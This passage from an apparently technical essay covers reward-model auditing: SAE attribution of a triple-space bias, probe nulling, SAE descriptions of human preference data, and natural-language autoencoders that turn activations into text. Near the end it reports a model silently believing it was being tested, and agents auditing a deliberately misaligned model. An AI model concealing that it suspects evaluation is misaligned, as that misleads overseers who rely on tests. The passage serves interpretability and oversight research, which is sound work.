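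Next, the auditor lists the other features that changed. No rewriting model was involved, so these changes show how the reward model processes the spacing. The auditor could use them to test the guess that extra spaces make stock disclaimers look less like disclaimers. If the guess is right, features for disclaimers should become less active on political questions, and this drop should account for much of the rise in reward. The auditor would then investigate the penalty on disclaimers rather than a preference for spaces. If most of the rise is in the error term $w \cdot \Delta\varepsilon$, the features can't explain the preference. This is quite likely because an SAE trained mainly on normally spaced text may reconstruct triple-spaced prose badly.

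The last step is the probe, and here the choice of pairs matters a great deal. In pairs pooled from all 20 topics, the average difference in reward is only 0.07, so nulling the resulting probe would remove only about that much from a typical pair. The preference on conspiracy theories would go from 2.37 to about 2.30. A probe built from political questions alone would remove the average effect of 1.39 there. If pairs on other topics lay equally far along the probe, nulling would have these effects:

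| Topic | Effect of triple spaces before | After nulling the political probe |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions | +1.39 | 0.00 |
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 | +0.98 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 | −5.07 |

The larger penalty on emails would do no harm, since triple spaces are unwanted there too. But two fifths of the preference on conspiracy theories would remain. The auditor should reject the correction if the effect persists on new political prompts, if accuracy on RewardBench 2 falls, or if the usual gap between good and bad responses shrinks sharply, as it did after Fein and colleagues nulled the hedging probe.

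For this bias, a developer could skip the probe and have a program collapse repeated spaces before scoring, except in code. A probe would be more useful for a preference like the one for invented details, which no simple program can remove.

### Describing the preference data

An audit of the reward model doesn't show where a preference came from. One way to find out is to apply an SAE to the preference data, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does with seven datasets. The SAE's input is a vector that an OpenAI model computes from the text of each response, so the method doesn't use the reward model's activations.

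For every pair, they subtracted one response's vector from the other's and trained a small SAE on the differences, with 32 features, about four of them active per pair. GPT-5 read five pairs on which a feature was strongly active and described how the responses differed. A smaller model then used the description to label 300 new pairs, and the team kept only features whose activity correlated significantly with those labels. Finally, they estimated how each feature relates to people's choices:

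$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ stops a feature from getting credit merely because it accompanies long answers. These are some of the results, as changes in the predicted chance that people choose a response:

| Dataset | The response… | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
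| LMArena (votes by users of a public chatbot site) | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment (responses written to reflect diverse values) | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
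| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In one dataset, people also wrote reasons for their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the written reason 60.4% of the time. The matching was fairly lenient, since at least one of four random inactive features also matched 33.3% of the time.

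Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model was trained on Anthropic's dataset, and the result for uncertainty fits the penalty they found for "I don't know". But a shift of 14 points around an even split corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.28, so this result explains the size of the penalty no better than nostalgebraist's phrase counts did.

A description of the data can suggest a test of the reward model, as the sustainability result shows. Movva and colleagues think annotators disliked responses that mentioned sustainability because it had nothing to do with the prompt. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to questions about it. An auditor could check this with edited pairs on prompts where sustainability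 is relevant.

Movva and colleagues also used a feature to correct the data. On LMArena, they found the 1,000 pairs in which one response most clearly refused and the other complied, often with a harmful request, and reversed the preference labels. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A new model trained after the reversal scored 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. In SAFER, by contrast, reversing labels on safety pairs made a reward model much worse.

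The SAE method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as an earlier method in which a language model reads the pairs and proposes principles. These included the dislike of refusals, which the earlier method missed. However, the paper notes that another method based on prompting language models also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety, so it isn't clear that this discovery required an SAE.

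A similar approach works on other kinds of training data. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run each text through a single "reader", Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has 65,536 features. They record each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, then look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance. Their measure is

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

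where $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both are. It is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If each of two features is active in 2% of texts and both are active in 1%, it is about 0.70. To avoid obvious results, such as "dog" and "pet", they keep only pairs whose labels have different meanings.

In one test, ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the patterns, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

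They then examined 10,000 of the example answers used to train the chatbot Tulu 3. Features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", which a language model baseline had missed. Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it.

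Jiang, Sun and colleagues also compared the responses of different chatbots. The SAE method found larger differences on average than a language model asked to propose them, and the language model approach used two to eight times as many tokens. Kempf and colleagues found the two kinds of method about equally accurate for comparing chat models, so the SAE method's advantage may depend on the data and the baseline.

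All of this describes the data, not the reward model's internals. Movva and colleagues point out that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. A reward model can learn the correlation in either case. It can also ignore a pattern in the data or extend one to new text, as seems to have happened with "Thank you. No problem!" Refitting the regression to the reward model's choices instead of people's would bring the method closer to an audit. A feature with a much larger coefficient for the reward model than for people would be a good candidate for testing with edited pairs. This too is only a proposal, and with 32 features it would find only broad preferences.

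### Translating activations into words

Feature lists may not remain the main way to read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more important to monitor their activations. Tools that turn activations into text already underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

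*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It is structured like an SAE, but with a written description in place of the list of feature activities. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to make the estimate as accurate as possible.

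In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. It also helped automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to that model's training data. These results are consistent with *AuditBench*, where a related tool did better than SAE features on the target that argued against AI regulation.

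For a reward model, a verbaliser's description of the activations could be easier to use than a list of SAE features. A description can express a combination, such as "a refusal that ends with a friendly offer of help", for which an SAE might have three unrelated features with poor labels. But a scalar reward model can't generate text, so to make a verbaliser, auditors would have to take the language model that the reward model was built from and train it to describe the reward model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained verbalisers for popular open models, but these may work badly on a reward model's late layers, as ready-made SAEs do.

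Descriptions also don't come with a measure of their effect on the reward. The reconstructor could provide one. Take a description $t$ of the final activation, delete the words about the friendly offer to get $t'$, and let $R$ be the reconstructor. The estimated effect of the deleted words is then

$$w \cdot \big(R(t) - R(t')\big).$$

This is a proposal, and errors along $w$ could distort the estimate, as they can with an SAE. Features are also simpler to compare at scale, because an auditor can count and rank them over a million responses, whereas summarising a million descriptions would require another language model.

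Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the verbaliser may include plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. In an audit of a reward model, edited pairs would provide this check, and a false description would only waste a test. An omission would be more serious, because no later step would reveal it.
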